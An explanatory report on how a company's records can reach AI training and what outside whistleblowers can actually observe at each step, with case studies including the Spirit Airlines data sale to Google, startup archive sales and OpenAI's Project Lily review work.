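# What an outside whistleblower can observe about a company's data entering AI training

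## How a company's records reach a model, and who can see each step

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. Developers also pay for material that never appeared there, including the emails, chat logs, code and forms that companies accumulate in ordinary business.

An outside whistleblower is a person who reports suspected misuse of data but does not work on the AI developer's training team or in its systems. This may be a clerk who saw a year of forms sent to an AI company, or a website operator who found an AI crawler in the server logs. Such a person often knows something real about how the data was collected, but the accusation they want to make ("they trained on our records") concerns a much later step.

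Public disclosure gives outside whistleblowers only limited help. Developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. The EU's AI Office supervises those summaries, but under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), it does not check whether any specific content went into a model.

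### Six kinds of use, two of them without training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that runs them. It receives text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. The training pipeline is the series of automated steps that collect, clean and select data and feed it to the model.

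OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that a model keeps no copies of its training text, so nobody can search a finished model for a claim form as they would search a database. But the model may still repeat sensitive training data, possibly word for word, as Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026) warn companies in *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*.

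When someone says that an AI company "used" a firm's records, they could mean any of six things. Four of them change the parameters.

Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns language and general facts. *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, a model report from April 2026, puts the training text at this stage at 20.7 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and needs far less text, since the developer trains the model further on chosen examples of good output, perhaps from a single trade. Human rating also comes after pre-training. The model writes several answers to one prompt, reviewers judge them, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer the reviewers preferred. The prompt might contain a company's record, which the reviewers would then read too.

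Practice environments are newer and harder to classify. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe them as simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with files in it. The developer sets a task, the model attempts it, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. If the simulated office contains a defunct startup's chat archive, the developer has, in one sense, plainly trained on that archive. The European Commission's notice supports this reading, since it leaves out material that a model merely reads while operating "unless the model actively learns from this input data". But this kind of training normally rewards what the model does and does not teach it to predict the text of the files around it, so a later test for memorised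 wording could easily find nothing.

Evaluation does not change a model's parameters. The developer gives the model a task, compares the result with a good human answer, and records a score. In January 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI and the data firm Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real files from past jobs. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026) describes the purpose as a human baseline for measuring models, and quotes an internal OpenAI document to that effect. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes the same project as training in its title, but quotes the same document. A contractor who uploaded a spreadsheet cannot tell from the upload which description is right.

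Using files as a test gives a developer a reason to keep them out of training, because a model that has already seen the test will score misleadingly high. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports the removal of 2.3 million documents because each shared a run of thirteen consecutive words or tokens with a test item. I would not rely on this incentive very far, because the same material can later be put to another use. Barber and Denain found that labs can use the same environment for practice, for testing or as a source of fine-tuning examples, and Anthropic, in its notice on model training, reserves the right to use the same training material at several stages and again for newer models.

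Retrieval is the use of a company's records that outsiders most easily mistake for training. The model looks up a document when it answers, without having trained on it, and its parameters don't change. Norris and colleagues describe a setup in which a company connects a model to a database and adds the retrieved text to the user's question as input. If an insurer's chatbot recites last week's claim, it has probably just retrieved the claim, even though the recital looks like proof of training.

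### The chain of links

"This developer trained a model on our records" is a provenance claim, meaning a statement about where training data came from or which data was not used. For the claim to be true, all six steps in a chain must have happened, and each step needs its own evidence.

1. **Held.** The firm had the record. A dated copy or a database entry is enough.
2. **Sent.** The record left the firm, for the developer or for a go-between. The evidence is an export or transfer log with a file, a date and a destination. A contract shows permission to send, and talks show even less: according to eWeek, OpenAI looked into buying data from closed businesses and then dropped the idea over worries about fully removing personal information.
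3. **Received.** The file arrived in the developer's storage. A storage record with the same size and the same hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) would show it.
4. **Prepared.** The developer turned the file into clean text, or into tasks. The evidence is data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and what each processing step did to it.
5. **Selected.** The prepared text made it into the mix for a particular training run. A list of the files in that mix, tied to the lineage, would show it.
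6. **Trained on.** The run fed the text to the model. The best evidence is the run manifest, the developer's list of exactly which data files went into that run, together with a log of how far the run got.

Routine processing removes records without anyone making a decision about a particular company. In the pool that *MobileLLM-R2* describes, removing duplicates cut 11.6 percent of the tokens, and further filters removed text in other languages and documents shorter than 50 words. Text that passes these filters may still never be used in training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a prepared corpus of about 2.28 trillion tokens and a pre-training run that stopped after about 210 billion, roughly 9 percent of one pass through the corpus.

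*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models, comes fairly close to providing good evidence for the last link. It identifies a sealed data release of 806 files, each with a hash, totalling about 805 billion tokens, and gives the number of training steps for each model. Someone with access to those files could check that they were the right ones. They would still need the lineage, because a hash can confirm a file's contents but not whose records went into it.

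A whistleblower can feel sure and still have a weak case, because the doubt about each link in the chain adds up. Someone who is 90 percent confident of each of the six links, given the ones before it, should be only about 53 percent confident of the whole chain (0.9 to the sixth power). Evidence from the end of the chain is stronger than evidence from the start. If a run manifest and its lineage lead back to the firm's own export file, then training happened, even if the transfer log is missing. Transfer logs alone, however many there are, can't show that training happened.

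### Five routes into the pipeline

Web crawling is the oldest route. Anthropic's crawler is ClaudeBot and OpenAI's is GPTBot. Both companies say website owners can block them with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Anthropic also says ClaudeBot does not enter password-protected pages. If that is true, company records reach a model this way only when someone has put them on the open web, on purpose or by mistake.

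A company's records can also reach a model through ordinary use of an AI product. When an employee pastes a customer's form into a chatbot to get a summary, the provider receives the form. Whether the provider may use it for training depends on the account. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists the conditions for consumer accounts: the user has allowed it, has sent feedback or has otherwise opted in, or a safety review has flagged the conversation. Business accounts fall under separate terms. The same form could therefore be subject to different rules depending on whether the employee pasted it from a personal or a work account.

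Contractors also supply material, by uploading files from old jobs, as in the OpenAI project, or by writing and labelling examples. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's Claude 4 documentation, which lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data.

AI companies have also bought datasets from publishers, app developers and data brokers for years, as Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) notes, and the trade now includes the internal archives of failed businesses. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a news digest's summary of the magazine's reporting, says that SimpleClosure, a firm that winds down startups, began brokering such sales in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 by October; larger deals include Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data.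 One buyer, Surge AI, builds practice environments and does not itself develop a leading model. A sale to such a company shows that the records reached an intermediary, but does not by itself show that any lab received them.

The least obvious route is through another model's outputs. Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers, and developers often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot, of feeding their own users' conversations into Claude and training on Claude's replies. Anthropic says some of those conversations contained sensitive information from major multinational companies. Anthropic is the injured party, so its account is not neutral. If the account is right, a model could be trained on details from a company's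 records that were repeated in another model's reply, and the company's transfer logs would show no sign of it.

### Five viewpoints

What a person can see depends mostly on their role. The table lists what each of five types of outsider can normally observe directly. "Customer" includes both customers of the firm that holds the records and users of an AI product.

| Viewpoint | Held | Sent | Received | Prepared | Selected | Trained on |
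|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the supplying firm | Yes | Yes, if they handle exports | Sometimes, from a delivery receipt | Only the firm's own cleaning before export | No | No |
| Data-entry or labelling contractor | Yes, for records on their screen | Sometimes | Sometimes, if they work on the developer's platform | Only the labels they add | No | No |
| Customer | Their own records | Only what they put into an AI product | Only what their AI account displays | No | No | No |
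| Website operator | Yes | Yes, in server logs | Partly: the log covers delivery, not storage | No | No | No |
| Tester of the finished model | No | No | No | No | No | Indirectly, from the model's behaviour |

The "selected" column is empty because none of the five people can observe that step. Four lose sight of the records before it, and the tester works backward from the model, using statistics instead of documents. Pairing a tester with a member of the supplier's staff is an improvement because it covers both ends of the chain, but the steps in between must still be inferred. The tester's result could also reflect a second copy of the text that reached the developer by another route.

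Barber and Denain report that even companies that build practice environments and sell them directly to labs often can't say how the labs use them. If the vendor doesn't know, a contractor two companies further removed from the lab is unlikely to know either.

### An invented case: the claims clerk

In this invented case, a clerk works on contract at a firm that processes insurance claims. Running totals on the export screen show the clerk that 1,200,000 claim forms went to an AI supplier over one year. Each form is about 250 tokens long. Nobody has told the clerk what the supplier does with them.

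The exports come to 300 million tokens (1,200,000 times 250). That would be about 0.0014 percent of the training text for *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, or one token in 69,000. The share would be larger in a smaller, later stage, such as the final phase of pre-training in *Think Twice*, which used about 40 billion tokens. The forms would make up roughly 0.7 percent of that, enough for a developer to care about.

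How many forms would get through is unknown. Claim forms share most of their wording, and the filter in *MobileLLM-R2* discards near-copies as well as exact ones, so a similar filter might remove a large part of the batch. If every form instead survived into a corpus like the one in *Closing the Loop*, and the run drew its 9 percent evenly, about 110,000 of the forms would have trained the model, but any one claimant's form would probably have been left out. It is therefore much harder to support a claim that a particular person's form was used than a claim that some of the company's forms were.

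There may also be an innocent explanation. The supplier may run a retrieval tool for the firm's own claims staff, or be testing a product that reads forms. It may be fine-tuning a private model that only the claims firm will use, which is training, but the contract may provide for it. It may instead be passing the forms to a developer of general-purpose models. The clerk would see the same totals on the screen in every case.

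So far, the clerk can say that the firm held the forms and that its system recorded them as exported. The remaining question is whether anything visible from outside could show that a developer trained a model on them and, if not, whose records would settle it.

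## Reading contracts, terms and sale documents

An outside whistleblower usually looks for the contract first. It names both companies, mentions the records, and may include a sentence about improving products, which people often read as an admission that the records are used to train AI.

A sentence in one of these documents can permit an action, require it, or give evidence that somebody did it, and the verb usually shows which. "Supplier may use the data to improve its services" is a permission, which the supplier might never act on. "Supplier shall delete the data within 90 days" is a duty, which companies sometimes neglect. Only a statement about the past, such as "Seller delivered 1,200,000 forms on 3 March", is evidence that something happened, and how good that evidence is depends on who made the statement and how they knew. The signatures prove that the parties reached an agreement,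 but not that anyone sent any data.

Similarly, a contract clause that forbids training makes training a breach, but it doesn't show that nobody trained a model on the data.

### The clauses to look for

The broadest permission to use data is usually in a clause about improving services. Training a model can count as improving a service, but so can fixing a bug or testing a new version on last month's inputs. When Google won an auction for the records of Spirit Airlines in August 2026, its spokesperson said that the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models", according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. That statement mentions models explicitly. If a clause mentions only "the services", its scope depends on how the contract defines them. For example, if "services" means one piece of claims software, the permission may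 not cover training a general-purpose chatbot.

Clauses on de-identified data (data with the details that tie records to people removed or changed) protect people, but they often loosen the contract too. A contract may tightly restrict "personal data" and then exempt anything de-identified. A file that counts as de-identified under one country's rules may not under another's. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reports that European data protection authorities adopted a stricter test in July 2026. Under that test, data is not anonymous if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from it, even without singling out that person's record.

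An onward-transfer clause lets the recipient pass the data to another company, which may then use it for its own purposes, whereas a subcontractor normally handles the data on the recipient's instructions. Both add companies between the original firm and any training run. A whistleblower who finds a data-labelling company on a supplier's list of subcontractors has learned who else might hold the records, but the supplier may have hired that company for a different customer.

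Retention clauses set how long the recipient may keep the files. They may not cover backups or de-identified copies, so this is worth checking. Deleting the files on time does not undo earlier training, so a deletion certificate can be accurate even if a model was trained on every record.

The audit right, which lets one party to a contract inspect the other's records, is the clause most likely to lead to real evidence. A broad one might cover storage logs or even a run manifest. But the right normally belongs to the company that signed the contract, so its clerks and customers can only ask the company to use it.

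Terms change, so a whistleblower needs the version in force on the day of each transfer, and any wording that applies new permissions to data the recipient already holds.

### Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data

Contracts for private data deals are rarely public. But Spirit, an American low-cost airline that stopped flying in May 2026, sold its internal records through a bankruptcy court in New York, so the drafts, bids and objections were filed with the court. Google won the auction on 14 August with a $10 million bid. Mercor, a startup that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

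Mercor offered to pay more if it could do the de-identification itself. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* puts that offer at $7 million, citing Business Insider. Airways Magazine puts it at $10 million, citing a court declaration by Spirit's investment banker, which is the better source. The two figures may come from different points in the auction. Spirit's advisers preferred Google's offer, which left the de-identification to a third party.

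The losing bid could mislead a whistleblower. According to PPC Land, Mercor's draft agreement had an extra exhibit with instructions for uploading complete data exports to a Mercor web address. A former Spirit employee who saw only that exhibit could reasonably conclude that Spirit had sent its archive to Mercor, but the exhibit belonged to a deal that would go ahead only if Google's fell through.

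#### What the schedule lists

Both drafts had the same one-page asset schedule, which marks each type of record "Included" or "Not Included". The table shows some of its rows, with counts from PPC Land. The last column shows each record type's status after the parties revised the deal in November, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026).

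| Records | Count in the schedule | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 100,000,000, from 80,000 accounts | Included | Still in |
| Microsoft Teams records | 500,000,000 | Included | Still in |
| Source code | 516 repositories, about 30 million lines | Included | Still in |
| Passenger booking records | 190,312,864 | Included | Revenue data still in |
| Employee records | 175,658 employees, from 1986 on | Included | Personnel records out |
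| Payroll records | 3,426,618 | Included | Out |
| Customer profiles | 97,500,000 | Not included | No change reported |
| Loyalty programme members | 50,200,000 | Not included | No change reported |
| Customer call recordings | 30,865,471 | Not included | No change reported |

The August schedule was a draft that the parties later changed, so it was not enough to support the claim "Google bought my payroll record."

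The counts are also less reliable than they look. Google agreed to take the assets "as is" and waived any claim about the accuracy or completeness of what Spirit had disclosed. So nobody promised that there were 100 million emails, and the round number looks like an estimate. The agreement's general description of the assets also conflicts with its schedule. The description covers marketing data such as campaigns, but the schedule marks the campaign rows "Not Included". PPC Land concludes that the schedule takes precedence because the general description defers to it. A reader who had only the general description would have wrongly concluded that the sale included the campaign data.

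The schedule does specify delivery formats, which are useful to an outsider. Microsoft 365 material was to stay in its native environment during the transfer, other business systems were to export to standard formats such as CSV or JSON, and each code repository was to arrive as its own archive. These instructions don't prove that anything was delivered, but a member of the IT staff could use them to work out what sort of export to look for in the logs.

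#### Who removes the names

Under the August agreement, Spirit would hand the files to a de-identification agent, meaning one or more outside firms "acceptable to or designated by" Google. The agent would remove or transform anything that could link a record to a particular consumer. It would then certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction, using California's consumer privacy standard and, for health information, the federal health-privacy rule. Google would receive the data only after that certification. Google would pay the agent and could comment on the process, and Spirit would have to consider those comments in good faith.

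The Next Web calls this standard commercial drafting, which seems fair. Google had also told the press that a third party would scrub the data before Google received it, which matches the contract. But the August agreement did not provide for an independent audit, which a listener might have assumed from that statement.

The agent also had to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", meaning the links between records, and this duty was in tension with the first. Suppose the agent replaces a flight attendant's name with the code E-4471. If the links survive, the same code appears on the attendant's emails, IT tickets and training records. These links account for a large part of the archive's value, since a model can follow a problem from the first complaint to the ticket to the software fix. They also make the de-identification easier to undo. A transfer between two airports, a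 date of leave and an unusual second language might together fit only one person, so a former colleague could work out who E-4471 is without seeing a name.

Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, found it odd that Google was relying on anonymised data here while arguing in two competition disputes that search data is almost impossible to anonymise. Search queries and airline records differ, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But emails are free text full of stray personal detail, so the difficulty Google described for search queries applies to them fairly well.

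#### Where the data may go next

The agreement let Google pass the de-identified data to other companies if they agreed by contract to keep it de-identified and not to intentionally link it to any person or household. PPC Land found no limit on the number of further transfers and no duty to disclose the recipients. If a Spirit memo appeared in another developer's model, the bill of sale to Google would not show how it got there or whether anyone had breached a contract.

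Spirit also kept the right to hold copies for winding down the business or complying with the law, and to sell its customer list, including each traveller's yearly spending, to hospitality or travel companies. Passenger data that surfaces elsewhere may therefore have got there without Google's involvement.

#### The objections, and the terms that followed

The flight attendants' union objected within days. According to Hong (2026), in *‘Adding insult to injury’*, its main complaint was that the deal's privacy terms protected consumers, although a disproportionate share of the data concerned employees. The agreement defined the excluded data as information linked to a "consumer" or otherwise counting as personal data under data protection law, and the union argued that this definition left staff with far weaker protection than passengers. Google replied that it would receive no personal information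 from the dataset.

SiliconANGLE reported that the judge postponed the sale until September. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, argued that neither the union nor the employees could enforce Google's promise not to re-identify anyone. They are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief on the union's side, but their point holds for most contracts, because a promise to the seller doesn't automatically give the people in the files a right to sue. In October, 121 members of Congress wrote to both companies that removing names and email addresses does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*.

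A court-appointed ombudsman reported that Spirit and Google had taken what Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told* calls "consequential steps" to protect consumers. EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) adds that the ombudsman had not assessed the risks to employees, so the report offered them less reassurance than it might have seemed to.

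The parties filed revised terms on 9 November, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The new terms excluded whole categories of staff records. Vasile lists medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information, and grievance and arbitration filings. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) gives an overlapping list that adds safety and disciplinary records and identification documents. Neither list includes the 148,018 employee tax forms in the August schedule. They probably count as payroll or personnel records, but a former employee who needs to be sure would have to check the court's order rather than a news story.

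The new terms also brought in an outsider to check the de-identification, but reports differ on what the check involves. Smalley describes a mandatory review of the de-identified data by an independent assessor, chosen in collaboration with the union. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* describes a narrower check, in which the reviewer must examine the contractor's own assessment of the re-identification risk before the contractor can certify the data. Vasile writes of a monitor who will oversee how Google handles the data. Anyone who cites "the independent review" as evidence should find out which of these took place, because a reviewer who reads only the contractor's risk assessment, and not the files, might not find a name that the contractor missed.

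#### What the papers leave open

The sale papers don't identify a model. Airways Magazine noted in August that Google had named no model, product or schedule, and in November that Reuters' account of Google's plans named none either. The court-appointed ombudsman reported that Google intends to train AI models on the data. That is good evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show whether the emails will be used in pre-training, in a practice environment, in a test, or not at all.

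The papers also can't show which emails survive. The November exclusions, as reported, name types of record. An email in which a pilot tells a manager about a heart condition is a medical disclosure, but it sits in a mailbox and not in a medical file, and what happens to it depends on how the contractor applies the rules. Small error rates matter at this scale. If the contractor missed an identifying detail in just one message in 10,000, about 60,000 of the 600 million emails and Teams records would still contain one. (That rate is only an illustration; nobody has published a real one.)

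Even the delivery is uncertain. In August, three months before the judge approved the sale, Google's spokesperson told reporters that "we acquired part of an enterprise dataset". On 18 November, EconoTimes reported that the court had yet to enter the written order and that nobody had confirmed the transfer. The union had agreed to withdraw its objection only if that order closely matched the terms it had negotiated. As of that date, the record supports fairly well that the seller held the data. It also supports an agreement to send the data, but not yet that the data was sent.

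### The archives of failed startups

Smaller sales happen without a judge, ombudsman or public docket, so outsiders depend on what the sellers choose to tell reporters. The fullest account is a Forbes report from April 2026, which beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* (2026) reproduces at length. When the transcription company cielo24 was closing down, its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, sold 13 years of the company's Slack messages, emails and Jira tickets (task-tracking records) as AI training data for "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

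*Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, a Gizmodo article citing Forbes figures, reports that SimpleClosure, the firm that handled the shutdown, had processed nearly 100 such deals over the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. The news digest cited earlier in this report says this brokering began in April 2026, but that seems to be when SimpleClosure launched Asset Hub, its marketplace for such data. The price range has at least one exception, since cielo24's payment was above it. If a hundred deals did fall within the range, they would total between $1 million and $10 million, and Google's offer for one airline's records would be at least as much as a year of these startup sales brought in.

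SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* advertises "3B+ tokens analyzed", more than 50 million lines of code analysed, and about 100 companies that "participated". These figures don't show that any data was sold or used for training. The same page says that names, addresses and phone numbers are removed before any data leaves the platform. This is the seller's description of its own process and may well be accurate, but the page gives buyers no test results. A message can also identify its author without any of those three details.

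On a page for founders, SimpleClosure describes the possible buyers of source code as AI labs, model developers and other companies that want to "license or acquire" it. An outright sale normally leaves one new owner, but the holder of an archive can license it to several buyers at once, so a former employee who learns that the company "licensed its data" may have several recipients to trace.

The word "training" is used loosely in this market. Ali Ansari's company, micro1, sells AI labs a mock holding company in which agents practise office tasks. In the Forbes report, he explains the demand by saying that model companies need the noise of real workplaces to "accurately test models". An archive that reached a product like this could be used to train agents through practice or only to test them, and the sale contract probably wouldn't show which.

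### Three readings that went wrong

The simplest mistake is to misread a list. PhocusWire, a travel industry news site, reported that Google's purchase of the Spirit data included customer complaints, website analytics and data on the loyalty programme. All three appear in the asset schedule, but according to PPC Land, those rows are marked "Not Included". The markings are in a column headed "Google's Data Purchase Request", so PhocusWire may have read the heading and the row names but missed the markings, which is easy to do on a dense page of a hundred-odd system names and numbers.

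A policy that permits AI training on members' data does not show that private messages were part of that data. LinkedIn introduced a data-sharing setting in August 2024 and revised its privacy policy that September to cover AI training. Its help page warned that opting out would not affect training that had already taken place. These changes led to a lawsuit in January 2025, when Alessandro De La Torre, a subscriber to LinkedIn's paid Premium service, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California. The suit accused LinkedIn of disclosing Premium members' private messages to other companies for AI training.

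LinkedIn called the claims false and without merit. De La Torre dropped the case before the end of the month, after LinkedIn gave the plaintiff's lawyers evidence that it had not trained AI on private messages. The withdrawal is fairly strong evidence in LinkedIn's favour, since the lawyers had good reason to continue if the documents had helped them. Other people still have to rely on the lawyers' judgement of what they saw. Internal records quickly ended a dispute that could have gone on for years if it had depended on the public wording alone.

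In November 2025, Malwarebytes, a security software company, warned that Gmail was reading people's messages and attachments to train Google's AI unless they switched off its "smart features". Google replied that it had not changed anyone's settings, that the smart features had existed for years, and that it does not use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. Malwarebytes then corrected its article, explaining that Google's rewritten, more prominent wording had led it to the wrong conclusion. The dispute never reached the question of what was in Google's internal records.

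Gmail's software processes the text of messages for tasks such as filtering spam and suggesting replies. Malwarebytes had inferred from this kind of processing that the developer trains on users' email, but the settings page supported only the claim that the software reads it. Google's denial is about Gemini and, as worded, doesn't cover any smaller model that Google might use inside Gmail. That gap isn't evidence that such a model learned from private mail, but people should read a company's denial as narrowly as they read its permissions.

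### The clerk's "service improvement" clause

Back in the invented case, suppose the clerk at the claims-processing firm has lawful access to the firm's contract with the AI supplier. An amendment contains this clause, also invented:

> Supplier may use Claims Data, in de-identified form, to maintain and improve the Services, and may engage subcontractors for that purpose. Supplier shall delete Claims Data within 90 days after this agreement ends.

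In the definitions, "Services" means the supplier's software for reading and sorting insurance forms, and "Claims Data" means all forms the firm provides "at any time". Another clause lets the firm inspect the supplier's records of use once a year.

The clause about improving the services permits some training, but it doesn't prove that any took place. Fine-tuning a form-reading model on de-identified claims would very likely count as improving the services. Training a general-purpose chatbot probably would not, although a supplier's lawyer could argue that a better general model also makes the form-reader better. The supplier could also stay within the clause without training anything, by using old forms to check that a software update still finds the policy number.

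The clerk has also noticed that the forms leave the firm with the claimants' names still on them. This doesn't breach the clause, which requires the supplier to de-identify the forms only before using them to improve its services. Spirit's agreement, by contrast, required scrubbing before delivery. The clerk can't tell from the contract whether the supplier actually removes the names before it uses the forms.

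The date of the amendment also matters. If the running total on the export screen was 700,000 forms when the amendment took effect and 1,200,000 at the end of the year, only the last 500,000 were sent under the new permission. Because "Claims Data" covers forms provided at any time, the supplier may now use the first 700,000 too, if it still has them. Whether it was allowed to train on them before the amendment depends on the older terms.

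The deletion duty protects less than it seems to, because it starts only when the agreement ends and it's unclear whether a de-identified copy still counts as Claims Data. The inspection right is much more promising, since an inspection could show what the supplier did with the files after receiving them. The clerk can't exercise this right personally, but can ask whether the firm ever has.

From the contract and the screen, the clerk could accurately write: "Since the amendment, the contract has allowed the supplier to use de-identified claim forms to improve its form-reading software. Our system recorded 500,000 forms as exported after the amendment. I don't know whether the supplier used any of them for training."

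## Reading data-entry, upload and labelling records

While a contract covers records in bulk, the people who type, upload, transcribe or rate them see one record at a time, usually on a screen with a few fields around it.

A clerk at the supplying firm handles records before they leave, while a labeller at a developer's contractor sees them after they arrive. The labeller can therefore describe later steps in the process but often doesn't know which company the records came from.

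### What each field supports

| What the worker sees | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The item, such as a form, photo or conversation | Somebody held this record, and it reached this screen | A person has to read it for ordinary business, such as paying a claim |
| Timestamps | The order of events, and which version of the terms applied | An automatic job may have stamped thousands of items with the time it ran |
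| Batch number | Which items the system grouped together, and how many | Software splits any long queue into batches |
| Project name | How somebody chose to label the work | An old template, or a word with another meaning |
| Instructions | What the company wanted workers to do with the item | The same task can serve training, testing or quality control |
| Answer categories | What kind of judgement the company was collecting | A team checking a finished product may ask the same questions |
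| Export status | The system marked the item as sent | The destination may be a backup or the firm's own database |

Answer categories are often the most useful field, because some of them have few possible uses. A box drawn around a lamp in a photo is rarely needed except to build or test image recognition. A choice between two chatbot replies is consistent with people rating a chatbot's output. But "Is the policy number correct?" could serve almost any purpose. If the clerk then types the right number, the firm has corrected its own record and also produced the kind of example used in fine-tuning, whether or not anyone intended it.

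Quality control can look suspicious to the workers who do it. In double-key entry, two clerks type the same form and software compares the results. The second clerk, seeing no reason to type a form the firm already has on file, might guess that the copy is for an AI company. Evaluation can also look like training, since a reviewer who sees a model's answer beside the correct one may only be helping to score the model.

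Some labelling tools have a field called "split", with the values "train", "validation" and "test". Developers divide labelled data this way to test a model on items it has not seen. The word "train" is better evidence in this field than in a project name, because software may use the field to assemble the training files. The field still records only a plan, and the developer can drop the batch later.

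A record marked "exported" may also refer to a failed transfer, because some systems set that status when the transfer starts and may leave it in place if the transfer fails. Confirming that the transfer finished would require a transfer log.

### Project Lily

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media obtained internal documents and real user prompts from an OpenAI project code-named Lily. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies.

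The leaked records included instruction manuals, Slack channels and user transcripts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Reviewers judged whether a reply answered the prompt and checked it for emojis, condescension, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). The guidelines allowed ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to". Reviewers flagged obvious factual mistakes but did not otherwise grade accuracy.

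Reviewers saw no usernames, but they could see a summary of the user's stored "memories" above the prompt (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). The summary sometimes included what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where in the world they might live. OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter strips out personal information first, but it warns on the model's page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through.

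A Lily reviewer could therefore know things that no clerk at an insurance company could. If a claim form appeared in a prompt, the reviewer would know that somebody had given it to ChatGPT and that OpenAI had received it and passed it on for review. The reviewer would not know who had pasted it in. It might have been an employee who wanted a summary or the claimant who wanted help with their own form.

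OpenAI's policy allows a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to access user content, including to improve its models. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it told users that people might read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after publication. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin adds that this applies to users who have switched the setting on, and that Anthropic says it removes account identifiers first. The leaked documents came from OpenAI's project, so the evidence about Anthropic is the company's own statement.

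The reviewers could not see what happened to a rating after they submitted it. Cox describes them as training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, while Tech Times UK calls the same work evaluation. Either description could be right. OpenAI could use the ratings to adjust a model's parameters. It could also count the complaints about emojis and rewrite the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, without changing the parameters. Some of the work probably fed into training, since the project aimed to improve replies and developers commonly train on ratings like these. That is much less certain for any particular conversation, because OpenAI may have discarded the rating or used it only as a measurement.

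#### The lawsuit's allegations

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on 16 September, two days after Cox's report. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that people at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. These allegations go further than the account of the documents above.

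The figure of "millions" is at least plausible. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) quotes a Guardian report on contractors who had ten minutes for each task rating the output of Google's AI products. At that pace, one reviewer could finish 48 tasks in an eight-hour day, and 300 reviewers would pass a million in 70 working days. OpenAI's reviewers may work at a very different pace, though, and several may rate the same conversation. The allegation about consent depends on the notices and settings that each user saw, which a reviewer can't work out from a transcript.

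### Footage from Meta's smart glasses

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published accounts from labellers who saw footage from Meta's smart glasses. The labellers worked for Sama, a data-labelling company in Nairobi that Meta had hired. An excerpt in *Meta’s AI smart glasses and data privacy concerns* describes their work as drawing boxes around flower pots and traffic signs, tracing contours, and naming objects such as cars. *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data* quotes the reporters, Lepapa, Abdigadir and Lindblom, to whom several workers described clips of bathroom visits and sex. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* also mentions bank details.

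The labellers' work is better evidence of training than a clerk's export screen. They did part of the "prepared" step themselves, and image-recognition models learn from labelled objects. But developers also need labelled clips for testing, and nobody at Sama could see which clips Meta later used for training and which for testing.

One worker told the Swedish reporters that "Meta has that type of content in its databases," a remark that Fortune (2026) repeated in March. This is a sensible inference, because the clips came to Sama through work for Meta. But the worker saw the clips on a screen at Sama and did not see Meta's databases, so a careful statement would separate what the worker saw from what the worker inferred.

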